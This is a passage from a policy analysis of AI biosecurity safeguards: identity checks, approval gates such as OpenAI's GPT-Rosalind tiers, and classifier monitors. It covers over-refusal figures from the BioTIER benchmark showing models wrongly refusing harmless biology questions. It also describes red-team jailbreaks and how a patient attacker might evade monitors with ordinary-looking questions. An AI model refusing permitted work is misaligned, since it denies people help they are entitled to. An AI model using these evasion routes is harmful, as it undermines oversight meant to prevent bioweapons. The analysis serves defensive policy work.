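Investigators also need a reason to ask for a developer's records. If the man in the example never raised a flag, the first lead would have to come from outside the AI company, perhaps from a suspicious DNA order or a worried colleague. The police may already have his name by then, and they would want the records as evidence against him. Verification helps more when the lead comes from a user's conversations. For example, a developer might run a better classifier over old conversations, find an account that now looks alarming, and tell the authorities whose it is.

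In biology, identifying and convicting an attacker may come too late, because a conviction can prevent a second attack but can't recall a released pathogen. Attribution therefore prevents a first attack mainly by deterring people who expect to be caught.

### What banks do

Banking is the usual precedent for checking everyone. The American rule, eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, requires a bank to collect a customer's name, address, identification number and, for an individual, date of birth before it opens an account. Americans must give a taxpayer number, but foreigners can give a passport number instead. The bank must then use documents or other means, such as a credit agency's records, to verify the customer's identity until it has a "reasonable belief" that it knows who the customer is. It must also check the customer against government lists of known or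 suspected terrorists, and keep the identifying information for five years after the account closes.

Even a bank may finish the verification "within a reasonable time after the account is opened". It must decide in advance what customers can do with the account in the meantime, and when to close it if the check fails. An AI developer could copy this by letting new users ask everyday questions while it checks their documents. Under the rule, banks must also plan for customers who have no valid photo ID.

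The international standard comes from the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that works against money laundering and terrorist financing. FATF (2012) sets out recommendations that countries adapt to their own legal systems, and the body last updated them in June 2026. CFATF's *Recommendation 10*, the text as its Caribbean counterpart publishes it, tells countries to prohibit anonymous accounts. Banks and other financial institutions must carry out customer due diligence, the formal name for these checks, on four occasions:

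- when they begin a business relationship;
- when a customer without an account makes a one-off transaction above $15,000 or €15,000, or certain wire transfers;
- when they suspect money laundering or terrorist financing;
- when they doubt the identity information they already have.

The first occasion is universal verification. The third is effectively flag-triggered checking, and it applies to customers the bank has already identified. Riskier customers also face enhanced due diligence, meaning closer checks and monitoring. AMLP Forum, a site for people who work against money laundering, gives the example of a business relationship with someone based in a high-risk country.

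Banks therefore check every customer and check some further, as DNA companies do. The *Interagency Interpretive Guidance*, issued by FinCEN (the US Treasury's financial crime bureau) and other agencies, says that an identification programme alone won't satisfy a bank's other duties, such as reporting suspicious activity. Banking is therefore a precedent for combining universal verification with monitoring, not for relying on verification alone.

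Bank accounts also show how criminals can get around a universal identity check by using other people's identities. A mule account belongs to someone who lets criminals move money through it. According to AMLP Forum, a review by the FCA, Britain's financial regulator, counted 238,396 suspected mule accounts closed in 2025. Without the total number of accounts, this figure doesn't show how common the problem is, but it suggests that many people will lend or sell an account in their own name, and that banks find these accounts by monitoring their activity.

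Lending a chatbot account would probably feel less serious than lending a bank account, since no money passes through it and families already share subscriptions. *BioTIER* lists shared credentials and spoofing among the obstacles to verified access in biology. A developer that verified every user would still need to notice when an account's questions no longer fit the person it had verified.

### Who proposes universal verification

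Most "know your customer" proposals cover only some users or some models. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, follows the example of banks and DNA synthesis companies, but would vet only people who seek access to a model with dual-use capabilities. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) calls customer checks "particularly promising" for specialised biology software. The proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy* is also aimed at dual-use capabilities. *BioTIER* would reserve some dual-use content for verified scientists under institutional oversight and leave everything on its permitted list freely accessible.

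*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposes checking only customers who rent enough computing power to train the most advanced models. It argues that covering all models would burden industry and collect "too much information to be useful". A chatbot company that kept every user's passport on file would have much the same problem, since nearly all its records would be about people no investigator will ever ask about.

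Two expert surveys show broad support for customer screening, but neither shows support for checking every user. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), 51 experts rated 50 practices for leading AI companies, and customer screening was one of seven that nobody opposed. The paper suggests that abstract wording may have contributed to the agreement. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) gave 76 experts a narrower definition, with checks only for models with very high misuse potential or for users who produce large amounts of output. Some experts objected that people could turn to open models, that states could get round the checks, and that the checks would invade privacy and exclude people. The study's list of eight priority measures left out customer screening but included input and output filtering,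 which flags depend on.

AI companies have also been selective about whom they verify. Anthropic checks only some of its users, and OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says the company "occasionally" needs more information, such as a copy of a government ID.

OpenAI's broadest check for developers began in April 2025 and applies to the API, through which other companies build OpenAI's models into their own software. Singh reported in *OpenAI introduces ID verification process for access to upcoming AI models* that the aim was to reduce unsafe use, and that a verified organisation could unlock the most advanced models. The requirement has since spread to certain products, features and programmes. Some require proof of identity and others require business documents, which may include an account of what the organisation does or how it intends to use OpenAI. People who fail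 the check keep the access they already had.

Whether a customer must pass this check depends on what they want to use, so it works more like a capability gate with a low bar than a condition of using the service at all. It also covers only the account holder. If a verified company builds an app with a million users, OpenAI has checked the company and perhaps one of its employees, but not the app's users. A universal rule would have to specify whether the app's maker must verify them. American banks, similarly, may rely on another regulated institution's identity checks under certain conditions.

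The GUARD Act, a child-safety bill, is the closest thing to universal verification. It would require age checks for users of AI chatbots, and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 22 to 0 in spring 2026, according to International Business Times UK's *What Is GUARD Act?* (2026). Biometric Update's *US lawmakers move to restrict AI chatbots used by kids* reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says companies would have to verify every user's age and might even have to do so for search engines that use AI. State legislators have introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, says many of them copy ineffective measures from social media, such as age verification.

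An age check such as a face scan can estimate that a user is over 18 without identifying them, and the company might delete the result at once. The GUARD Act could therefore make every adult go through a check without giving investigators a record or stopping banned users from returning. To help with biosecurity, the law would have to require companies to establish and keep users' names, which is what some of the bill's opponents fear. Jibran Ludwig of the campaign group Fight for the Future called the bill "a Trojan horse for universal online ID checks", according to Biometric Update.

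Ashkhen Kazaryan of The Future for Free Speech similarly objected that such checks burden the speech and association rights of adults as well as minors. Someone with a question about an illness, a violent partner or an employer's fraud may decide not to ask it if they must give their real name. A check triggered by dangerous biology queries would spare most of these people, while a universal check would apply to all of them before they asked anything.

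## The case for approving users before they reach sensitive capabilities

A capability gate would also spare most of these people, because it applies only to those who want a sensitive model or function. Anyone who wants to use such a model needs approval, whether they have never asked about biology or have asked questions that worried the developer.

Suppose a developer runs a general chatbot and a second model that gives expert help with virology experiments. A law student can use the chatbot for years without submitting any documents. A virologist applies for access to the second model, sends evidence about herself and her laboratory, waits two weeks, and can then ask it whatever her work requires.

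The main advantage of approving users in advance is that the developer doesn't have to infer intent from a single question. A classifier has seconds to flag a suspicious query, but a developer can spend weeks reviewing an application because nobody is waiting mid-conversation. The check also happens before the user gets any sensitive answers. As with checks triggered by flagged queries, the developer checks fewer people, so it can ask each of them for much more than a passport.

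The man who spent two months asking ordinary questions would need approval only if his project required the restricted model. Then careful wording wouldn't help him, because he would have to apply before he could ask anything. But if he could learn enough from the general chatbot, he would never have to apply. The value of requiring approval depends on how much of what an attacker needs is available only through the restricted model.

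### Earlier proposals

*Superintelligence Strategy* and Google DeepMind's safety team proposed vetting the users of dual-use models in 2025, before the programmes that now do so began.

DNA companies may move towards preapproval too. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* (Beal and Alexanian, 2025) sets out a three-phase roadmap for the United States. Companies first prove that they have screening systems that work at a basic level. They then meet full standards for screening sequences and customers. Customer preapproval comes only in the last phase, along with an anomaly-reporting system like the one in aviation.

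Preapproval could help the scientist at the diagnostics company, whose order arrived several days late because the provider had to ask about his work. He could answer those questions once, before ordering anything. Preapproval probably comes last in the roadmap because the industry's standards for judging customers are less mature than those for judging sequences, and judging customers still depends on people talking to each other.

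### OpenAI's life sciences programme

Preapproval is still a plan for most DNA orders, but OpenAI already uses it for AI. In July 2025 the company released ChatGPT agent, the first model it treated as having "High" capability in biology, and added stronger safeguards, which got in the way of some scientists. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges the "high friction" and describes a plan to give selected institutions a less restricted version of the company's services.

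On 16 April 2026, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a separate model for such users. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (OpenAI, 2026) describes it as a model for biology, drug discovery and turning laboratory findings into treatments. At first only vetted enterprise customers in the United States could use it, including the drug companies Amgen and Moderna. Yunyun Wang, who leads OpenAI's life sciences products, said the company limited access to get the most use out of the model while reducing the potential for misuse, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research*.

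OpenAI restricted access to GPT-Rosalind but not to the tools. On the same day, it released a free plugin that connects its models to more than 50 biological databases and other scientific tools. Anyone can use the plugin with OpenAI's general models, but only approved customers can use it with GPT-Rosalind.

The company then widened access in steps. In late May, OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* invited developers of biodefence tools anywhere in the world to apply, and extended access to selected US government and allied partners. Fourth Eon Biosecurity, one of the first developers, planned to test the model in its systems for screening DNA orders. On 11 September, OpenAI ended the preview and opened GPT-Rosalind to eligible organisations worldwide. In October, *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* announced sponsored access for academic laboratories.

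By November, a biologist could get help from OpenAI's models at four levels:

| Access | Who can get it | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| General service | Any user | General models, with automated checks on some biology requests |
| Trusted Access for Biology Research | Vetted organisations | General models for approved biology work |
| Rosalind Discovery | Approved organisations | Rosalind 5.5 for everyday scientific work, with its own safeguards and stricter monitoring than Research |
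| Rosalind Research | Organisations that pass a further review | GPT-5.5 Rosalind Research for frontier work; GPT-6 Rosalind Research for a limited set of these organisations |

According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, an organisation needs a business or enterprise agreement with OpenAI to apply for either Rosalind tier. Laboratories at American universities can apply through the academic plan instead. Buying a subscription does not give access, and approval for one laboratory does not extend to the rest of its university.

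### What applicants have to show

OpenAI approves organisations, and each organisation chooses which of its staff may use the model. OpenAI therefore checks the applicant and their organisation, but relies on the organisation to know its own scientists.

For the general models, OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires a verifiable identity and affiliation, authority to apply on the organisation's behalf, and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. Approved uses range from vaccine development and public health to supervised teaching, as long as the organisation described the work in its application. OpenAI may ask for more documents before approval or at any time afterwards.

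The contract also addresses misuse by insiders through channels for reporting misconduct, regular reviews of who has access, background checks where appropriate, and a named person who watches for insider threats. Customers must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if they suspect unauthorised access or misuse. A false statement on the form is a serious breach of contract, and OpenAI can suspend access without a refund.

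The standards for GPT-Rosalind are similar. For the preview, OpenAI's *Request access* listed standards that included legitimate research with a clear public benefit, strong oversight and tight security. After submitting the form, applicants had to complete a government ID check and provide basic business information. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) adds that the company reviews whether the proposed use is credible and screens non-government applicants for fraud and compliance problems.

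OpenAI's application process is much closer to the legitimacy check in DNA synthesis than a passport and selfie check is. OpenAI learns what the work is, which institution backs it and who is responsible for safety there. But applicants confirm many of their own controls just by ticking boxes on a form, so the check's reliability depends heavily on how often OpenAI asks for proof.

Smaller users may struggle to qualify. A twelve-person diagnostics company would have to put an employee in charge of insider threats, and the hobbyist in HHS's example would have no organisation to apply through. OpenAI's approval requirements are stricter in this respect than the guidance for DNA companies, which allows amateurs to show that their orders are legitimate.

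### What stays in force after approval

OpenAI relies heavily on approving users in advance. The system card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, the version it released in June, describes trusted access as the primary safeguard. OpenAI trained the model not to refuse sophisticated biology questions and chose not to run the automated monitors that would block potentially unsafe answers in real time.

OpenAI still trained GPT-Rosalind to refuse malicious requests whose answers would give real help towards a biological weapon, and it kept the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.5, the general model GPT-Rosalind is built on. Customers can use GPT-Rosalind only for internal work, so a company can't build it into a product for outsiders or share its login details.

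OpenAI also monitors approved customers, using automated classifiers, signs of trouble in an account or organisation, information from the customer and, where available, review by specialists. It looks for weapons work, malicious hacking, unauthorised access and use outside the approved purpose. It can ask the customer for an explanation, restrict the account or revoke access.

Developers still flag queries from approved users, but these flags are easier to interpret. If an anonymous user asks a detailed question about a virus, the developer has only the question to go on. If the user belongs to a laboratory that OpenAI approved for work on crop genetics, a reviewer can see that the question doesn't fit that work and knows whom to ask about it. The same question would fit the work of a vaccine laboratory.

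Without real-time blocking, a reviewer may see a conversation only after the model has answered a laboratory that OpenAI should not have approved, or somebody who has taken over a scientist's account. The two later tiers partly address this. Discovery customers have passed less review than Research customers, and OpenAI monitors them more strictly.

### Anthropic and the makers of biological design tools

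Anthropic limits access to biology capabilities in two ways. First, it offers some models only to vetted organisations. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes one of these, the company's most capable model for cybersecurity and life sciences research. Second, Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that are "more permissive for biology-related work". Opus and Sonnet are general models that scientists could already use, so for them approval loosens the safeguards.

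Few specialised biological design tools have safeguards of any sort, though they ought to be the easiest to restrict to approved users. A program that designs proteins does little else, so its developer could require everyone to apply for access without affecting people outside the field. But many of the riskiest tools are open source, so their developers have no way to require approval.

### Where sensitive capability begins

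A general model is harder to divide. It learned virology, contract law and cookery in the same training, and it has no separate part that a developer can lock. Wybitul's expert modules would create one, but they are untested. Someone has to decide which biology counts as sensitive.

Biology has no clear line between dangerous and beneficial work. Anthropic points out that scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. The blood pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom components that make blood pressure crash. A rule that required approval for all work on dangerous substances would restrict a good deal of medicine.

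Experts disagree about the risk of some DNA sequences, even though they can examine the exact sequence. Beal and Alexanian draw on an analysis by the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, in which experts agreed on the risk of about 76 per cent of the sequences in screening test sets, disagreed about 5 per cent, and knew too little about the remaining fifth to classify them with confidence. Beal and Alexanian would enforce the rules where experts agree and leave the rest for further research. An AI developer can't set uncertain cases aside like this, because its model has to respond in some way to every question it receives.

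Offering a separate model, so that users need approval for one product but not the other, only partly solves the problem, as GPT-Rosalind-5.5 shows. OpenAI made it by giving GPT-5.5 further training in the life sciences, and rated both models "High" for biological and chemical capability. In a test based on real laboratory protocols, the restricted model scored 63.2 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 55.8 per cent. The restricted model did worse than GPT-5.5 on a set of virology troubleshooting questions, though OpenAI had not trained it specifically in virology.

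In virology, at least, customers approved for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 therefore seem to benefit more from its refusing fewer questions than from any extra knowledge it has. The general model has much of the same knowledge of dangerous biology, which OpenAI has to protect by means other than approving users.

General models can now do more of the work of specialised software. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, from November 2026, reports that these general models can design protein structures and sequences by reasoning and writing code. Laboratory tests found evidence that the designs bound to their targets, for five different targets. A developer that required approval only for its specialised protein-design software would now leave a similar ability available without approval.

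The developer could restrict every model this capable, as Anthropic does with Mythos. That boundary is clear, but the law student would lose the best model for contracts because it is also good at virology. With Fable 5, Anthropic could have held the model back until the safeguards improved, which would have delayed its general release by weeks or months. The company instead released it with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a weaker model.

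Anthropic has already moved that boundary once. In August it rewrote the rules the classifier learns from, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier. In its tests, the number of biology questions sent to the weaker model fell by about 85 per cent. More people could get help from Fable 5 with laboratory results, symptoms and coursework. Anthropic kept a safety margin, so the classifier still blocks some questions that are very likely harmless.

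### When the gate depends on a flag

In a general model, unapproved users face restrictions when a classifier flags their question. The developer may refuse to answer, pass the question to a weaker model, or invite the user to apply for access. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* describes automated checks of this kind in ChatGPT, Codex and the API. Some requests take longer while a check runs, and some get no answer. OpenAI tells users that a notice about these checks doesn't alone mean it has found a policy violation.

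For the user, this is hard to distinguish from flag-triggered checking. It can also go wrong in the same ways, because the developer still has to judge individual questions, which it had set out to avoid. A nurse whose ordinary question is wrongly classified as sensitive may need an approval meant for research organisations, and an unapproved user whose sensitive question is missed gets an answer that was supposed to be restricted.

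The classifier's task is still somewhat easier than finding harmful intent. It has to identify whether a question belongs to a restricted subject, which depends mostly on the words, while the people who review applications judge the user's motives. If a virologist and an attacker ask the same question, the classifier should flag both, and the reviewers should approve only the virologist. The developer can therefore accept flagging many harmless people, as long as those who need an answer can get approval in reasonable time.

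The number of people this affects depends on where the developer draws the line. When Fable 5 first appeared, its classifier covered almost all of biology. If Anthropic had made approval the only way past it, almost everyone with a biology question would have needed verification. Restricting only a few research topics would affect few people outside those fields, but it would let through more of the ordinary-looking questions that a patient attacker might rely on. The BioTIER benchmark is one attempt to work out which questions belong on each side of the line.

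A separate restricted model still has an advantage over a classifier alone. Someone who gets a question past the safeguards on a general model still can't use capabilities that only the restricted model has. This advantage shrinks whenever a developer releases a better general model, as OpenAI's work on protein design suggests. To preserve it, the developer has to keep its restricted models well ahead in the areas that matter for safety, or require approval for more of its general models.

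## Whether a flag can find harmful intent in ordinary questions

Restricting one model does not address the questions people ask other models. Developers rely on flags for those questions, and the choice between the three rules depends largely on how much harmful intent a flag can detect.

### What there is to inspect

A DNA synthesis company inspects the product it is about to ship. A gene from a listed virus encodes the same protein whoever orders it, so software can find the match without knowing anything about the customer. Sequence screening misses some hazards too, but the order always includes the sequence to be examined.

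A dual-use question may contain nothing hazardous, because the hazard lies in how the person will use the answer. The hazard can also depend on the person's other questions, since someone can pursue a harmful aim through several requests that each look harmless.

No classifier that sees only the text, however advanced, can distinguish an attacker from a legitimate user who asks the same questions. Suppose an immunology student and an attacker ask the same sixty questions, and each question has an independent 1 per cent chance of raising a flag. The chance of at least one flag is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45 per cent, for each of them. A more sensitive classifier would raise that chance equally for both.

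Two people with different aims would rarely ask exactly the same questions. An attacker probably needs some information that few students want, and people often reveal more about themselves than they intend. Whether a classifier can detect these differences depends partly on how much of a person's activity it covers.

### Queries, answers, conversations and accounts

The smallest unit a developer can flag is a single query. A classifier can check the query before the model writes anything, which takes little time or computing power. This check works well when someone asks outright for help with a weapon, but it cannot take account of anything the person said before.

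The model's answer is more like a DNA order than the user's query is, because the answer is what the developer is about to deliver. Wybitul's design sorts answers instead of queries, and OpenAI uses a similar idea in part of its training. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes "safe completions", a method that trains a model to keep its output safe instead of deciding whether the user means well. When asked about a dual-use topic, the model can explain the general science and leave out the practical detail. The developer then doesn't have to guess at intent, but the virologist and the attacker get the same limited answer.

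Earlier messages in a conversation can make an ordinary question suspicious. Someone who asks how long a stomach bug stays infectious is probably a parent with a sick child, but the question looks suspicious if he wrote three messages earlier that he wanted to ruin his brother's wedding. OpenAI has tested its models on conversations about self-harm and violence in which, typically, no single message reveals the user's intent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports significant gains on all of these tests, which the company also ran with a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. So AI systems can detect some intent that no single message reveals. But a calm person asking about cell culture may leave none of the emotional clues that people in distress or in a rage tend to leave.

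The account history is the largest unit, and the only one that could show a project developing over months. HHS had a similar reason for asking DNA providers to consider the pieces of a customer's order together. But an AI developer's records may be incomplete. Some business customers have agreements under which OpenAI does not keep its models' outputs, although it still screens them for biological hazards. When another company builds an app on OpenAI's models, thousands of people may appear as one customer. OpenAI introduced a "safety identifier" with GPT-5 so that such companies could show which user sent each request. It said it would recommend the identifier to companies whose traffic included repeated requests for harmful biology, and might cut off those that declined to use it.

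A longer record also gives honest specialists more chances to look suspicious. A scientist who has worked on a dangerous virus for ten years will have a far more alarming query history than an amateur who has just begun to read about it. An account-level classifier has to recognise that the scientist's questions make sense together. This is easier if the developer already knows where she works, as it does with approved users.

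### OpenAI's biology monitor

OpenAI has published a fairly detailed account of a working system that uses all four units. In June 2025, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* announced that monitors would run on every product that used the company's frontier models and block answers that looked unsafe. A blocked answer would also trigger an automated review, and people would take over when needed.

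A month later, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) explained the stages:

1. A fast topic classifier decides whether a piece of text is about biology. If it isn't, the check ends there.
2. A reasoning model, which is slower and works through the text before it decides, sorts biology content into categories of risk. The system blocks content in the more dangerous ones.
3. Automated systems and human experts look through conversations for accounts that may have broken the rules. OpenAI can ban the user and, in extreme cases, tell the police.

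The first two stages run on the user's message, on anything the model sends to or receives from outside tools, and on the final answer.

OpenAI's second stage sorts answers by what they make possible. "Biological weaponization" covers help that has hardly any legitimate use. "High risk dual use biology" covers help that would make a real difference to someone designing, modifying or growing an agent that can replicate itself, which OpenAI notes includes work on vaccines and medicines. "Low risk dual use biology" covers general explanations that wouldn't directly enable an experiment. A vaccine developer's request for detailed help falls in the middle category whatever her motives, much as the scientist at the diagnostics company triggered the sequence screen.

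Two measures describe how well such a system works. Recall is the share of hazardous items that it flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. In July 2025, OpenAI reported these results:

| Stage | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | 83.8% | 64.7% |

The reasoning monitor missed about one hazardous example in six, and about one in three of its flags was wrong. OpenAI had deliberately made the test hard by including borderline cases and successful jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) that an earlier version of the monitor had missed. Biology experts labelled every example by hand. The topic classifier had an easier test, on text that resembled ordinary traffic, and OpenAI set its threshold to catch at least 95 per cent of biology content. The company said it had accepted lower precision in exchange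 for higher recall, and that the system would sometimes block safe uses.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest because OpenAI has since changed the system. It used the same monitor for GPT-5 in August 2025 and repeated the figures without retesting. In July 2026, it added activation classifiers to two of its three GPT-5.6 models. These detect patterns in the model's internal calculations that suggest it may be about to write something harmful. The system then pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether to block it. Activation classifiers also help with the first stage, and a flag from any topic classifier sends the text to the reasoning monitor.

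For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported that the whole system had a recall of 94.8 per cent in biology. Recall was 87.7 per cent on users' prompts and 89.7 per cent on the model's answers. If the overall figure counts an exchange as caught when the system flagged either part, the two checks tend to miss the same cases, because together they would have caught nearly 99 per cent if their errors were independent. OpenAI gave no precision figure with these results, so the results don't show how many harmless exchanges the monitor stopped.

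The choice of test examples matters more than the missing figure. OpenAI drew them from borderline or plausibly dangerous cases in real traffic, conversations that its investigators wanted the system to catch, and invented examples of behaviour it had not yet seen. Experts and employees then confirmed the labels. This is a sensible way to build a test, but all the real cases had already attracted somebody's attention, so they could not include a project made up of ordinary questions that nobody noticed. Recall of 94.8 per cent therefore means that the monitor finds most of what OpenAI recognises as hazardous.

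The model's own refusals add another layer. OpenAI trains them separately from the classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail on the same questions. In OpenAI's tests of this layer alone, GPT-6 Astra gave safe responses to 99.8 per cent of the most severe biology prompts, up from 94.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and to 97.0 per cent of dual-use prompts, up from 91.1. It did slightly worse on harmless prompts, avoiding unnecessary refusals 97.8 per cent of the time, down from 98.9.

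### Why OpenAI worries less about a single miss

OpenAI does not expect to catch every hazardous answer. In its threat model, an attacker would have to probe the system for weeks or months and would need repeated help tailored to his failed experiments, so one missed answer would not be enough. Frequent refusals or a ban would interrupt him.

Tests of GPT-5 gave this argument some support. Participants on a platform run by the security company Gray Swan made 28,367 attempts to get help with bioweapons tasks, and the system blocked them every four messages on average. The UK AI Security Institute found one jailbreak that evaded every layer of safeguards. OpenAI was patching it, and said that anyone developing it in practice would have raised numerous flags and eventually lost their account.

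All these testers were trying to get something the system was built to refuse, so they kept getting refused. The argument is strong for attackers like them, but much weaker for someone who asks only questions that OpenAI intends the model to answer. That person is never refused, so the account reviewers see no failed attempts and have nothing to escalate. He would also get less help, because the model withholds the detailed troubleshooting that OpenAI believes an attacker needs most. The danger he poses depends on how much the permitted answers could help him.

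When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it said a remaining risk was that users could combine individually harmless information from different sessions. It judged the risk low because novices in one of its safeguard tests had been unable to get significant help. That was reasonable evidence about GPT-5, but models have since become more capable. GPT-6 Astra achieved the highest score that SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, had yet recorded on its virology troubleshooting test. Permitted answers from a more capable model may also be more useful, so the GPT-5 result may not apply to newer models.

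### What BioTIER measures

SecureBio also produced *BioTIER*, published in July 2026, which tests models from many developers on the same questions. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote its 542 prompts, and each prompt passed three rounds of expert review. The prompts range from one-sentence questions to research scenarios several paragraphs long. The writers varied the tone and avoided relying on alarming words, so that a model couldn't do well just by refusing every prompt that contained "dangerous". Several AI companies helped pay for the work, but no funder had a say in the questions or the analysis.

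The prompts fall into three sets. The first has 249 questions on a narrow range of topics that could contribute to a catastrophe. The second has 149 questions about dual-use research, which verified scientists should be able to ask about but general users should not. The third has 144 harmless questions that every model should answer. Many of these are deliberately close to the boundary, such as questions about general or widely known information on virology, biosafety and the history of bioweapons.

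The researchers put each question to 52 models from ten developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek, and repeated it ten times. If the developer's filter stopped the response, they counted it as a refusal. Otherwise, three smaller AI models voted on whether the response contained what the user had asked for. An answer with warnings still counted as an answer, but a response with only general or related information counted as a refusal. All three graders agreed about 96 per cent of the time.

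Models differed widely on the questions they were supposed to refuse. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4 per cent of them, and the most permissive model, whose weights anyone can download, refused 5.6 per cent. Every open-weight model refused fewer than half. The models differed much less on the harmless questions, and most answered more than 98 per cent of them.

The strictest models made the most mistakes in the other direction. SecureBio has also run the benchmark on OpenAI's newer models with their safeguards switched on, and OpenAI published the results in its card for GPT-6 Astra. Together they show the trade-off:

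| Model | Risky questions wrongly answered | Harmless questions wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.6% | 23.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.5% | 21.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 17.1% | 4.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.8% | 1.0% |

The Claude models' wrongful refusals were concentrated near the boundary, so an ordinary biology student would encounter fewer of them than the table suggests. Anthropic's models were also more likely than other developers' models to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was somewhat more restrictive than GPT-5.6 Sol. It answered half the share of risky questions that GPT-5.6 Sol did, and the share of harmless questions refused rose from about one in a hundred to about one in twenty.

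Stricter safeguards don't always affect harmless questions this much. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 45.5 per cent of the risky questions in May and 73.5 per cent when the researchers repeated the test on 2 July, but its results on harmless questions hardly changed. None of its refusals in May came from a filter outside the model, but almost all of them did in July. Over the same few weeks, the share of risky questions refused fell from 67.2 to 52.3 per cent for GPT-5.5 and from 80.2 to 68.0 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.20. Only Claude Opus 4.8 stayed the same, at about 95 per cent. A developer can change its safeguards without releasing a new model, so any published error rate may be out of date within weeks.

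Anthropic has gone further with its newer models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 explains that the two are forms of one model, and that Fable, the form for general use, has extra safeguards against certain biology tasks. When the original Fable 5 came out in June, its flagged queries went to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class AI model*. Opus 4.8 was among the strictest models in BioTIER, so a dangerous question that raised a flag still went to a model that refused most such questions.

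BioTIER is good evidence that safeguards can recognise sensitive subjects, but it was not designed to show whether they can recognise intent. Each test is one question and one response, with no earlier conversation, account or information about who is asking. The right response to the 149 dual-use questions depends on the user, and the benchmark assumes an unverified one. A perfect score would mean that a system classified subjects as SecureBio's experts did. An attacker who asked only about permitted subjects would get an answer every time, which would be correct under BioTIER's rules.

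The grading also counts a wrong or incomplete answer to a risky question the same as an accurate one, so the error rates overstate how much the models helped.

### From single prompts to whole projects

None of these figures can be converted into the chance of catching an attacker, because a model's errors are not independent. BioTIER shows that a single theme, which the researchers left unnamed for safety, accounted for more than 40 per cent of the risky questions that the four strictest models answered. The worst of these four answered 83 per cent of the questions in that theme, and most of the 52 models answered all of them. If errors were independent, an attacker who needed answers to three risky questions, from a model that wrongly answers 5 per cent of them, would get all three about once in 8,000 attempts. If all three questions fell within that theme, and the model answered 83 per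 cent of such questions, he would get all three answers more than half the time.

The detection rate could also be higher for a whole project than for a single prompt, because a project might involve dozens of requests that each have a modest chance of raising a flag, and the developer may need only one flag to start looking more closely. Whether it is higher depends on what the project requires and whether any of those requests differ from what other users ask. Tests on separate prompts can't settle this, however many prompts they include.

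OpenAI's test of its safeguards for GPT-5.6 comes closer. OpenAI developed six tasks that stand in for parts of a project to create a new biological threat. Its red-teamers, the people it employs to attack its own systems, attempted the tasks, and the safeguards caught 93.5 per cent of the key prompts. This is encouraging because the prompts came from people pursuing a goal, but the figure does not show how many tasks the red-teamers completed with the remaining 6.5 per cent, or what they achieved with prompts that weren't considered key.

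Another benchmark, BioSecBench-Refusal, contains 46 research tasks that conceal a hazard and 61 routine ones taken from the scientific literature. *BioTIER* describes it as a test of whether an AI agent points out the hidden hazard without refusing the routine work. The hazards aren't obvious from the request, but each sits within a single task rather than emerging over months of use. SecureBio plans to extend BioTIER to longer conversations.

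A convincing study would use the project as its unit of analysis. Experts would design harmless stand-ins for dangerous projects, and testers would pursue them over several weeks on ordinary accounts, with every safeguard running. Some of these projects would consist only of questions the developer's policy allows. Working scientists would carry out legitimate projects in the same fields over the same period, and flag reviewers would not know which projects were stand-ins. An outside organisation would run the study and could publish the totals without revealing the questions.

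The results would have to include the shares of dangerous and legitimate projects that raised a flag. For the dangerous projects, they would also have to include how much help each tester had received before the flag, because a flag raised after the last important answer cannot prevent anything. Even good rates for both kinds of project could produce a great many mistaken flags among millions of users, as the numerical comparison of the three rules will show.

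The shares of dangerous and legitimate projects that get flagged would largely settle which rule makes sense. If flags caught 90 per cent of the dangerous projects and 5 per cent of the legitimate ones, classifiers would be detecting something close to intent, and a developer could reasonably wait for a flag before checking anyone. If they caught 90 per cent of both, they would be detecting sensitive biology, and telling attackers from scientists would depend almost entirely on the check that followed. If they caught only 20 per cent of the dangerous projects, a check triggered by flags would never reach four attackers in five, however strict it was.

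## What a check can establish about a user

All three rules depend on a check that separates honest users from dangerous ones. The check might establish a user's identity, institutional affiliation, stated purpose, and actual intent. Developers care most about intent, which is the hardest of the four to find evidence for.

### The evidence for each

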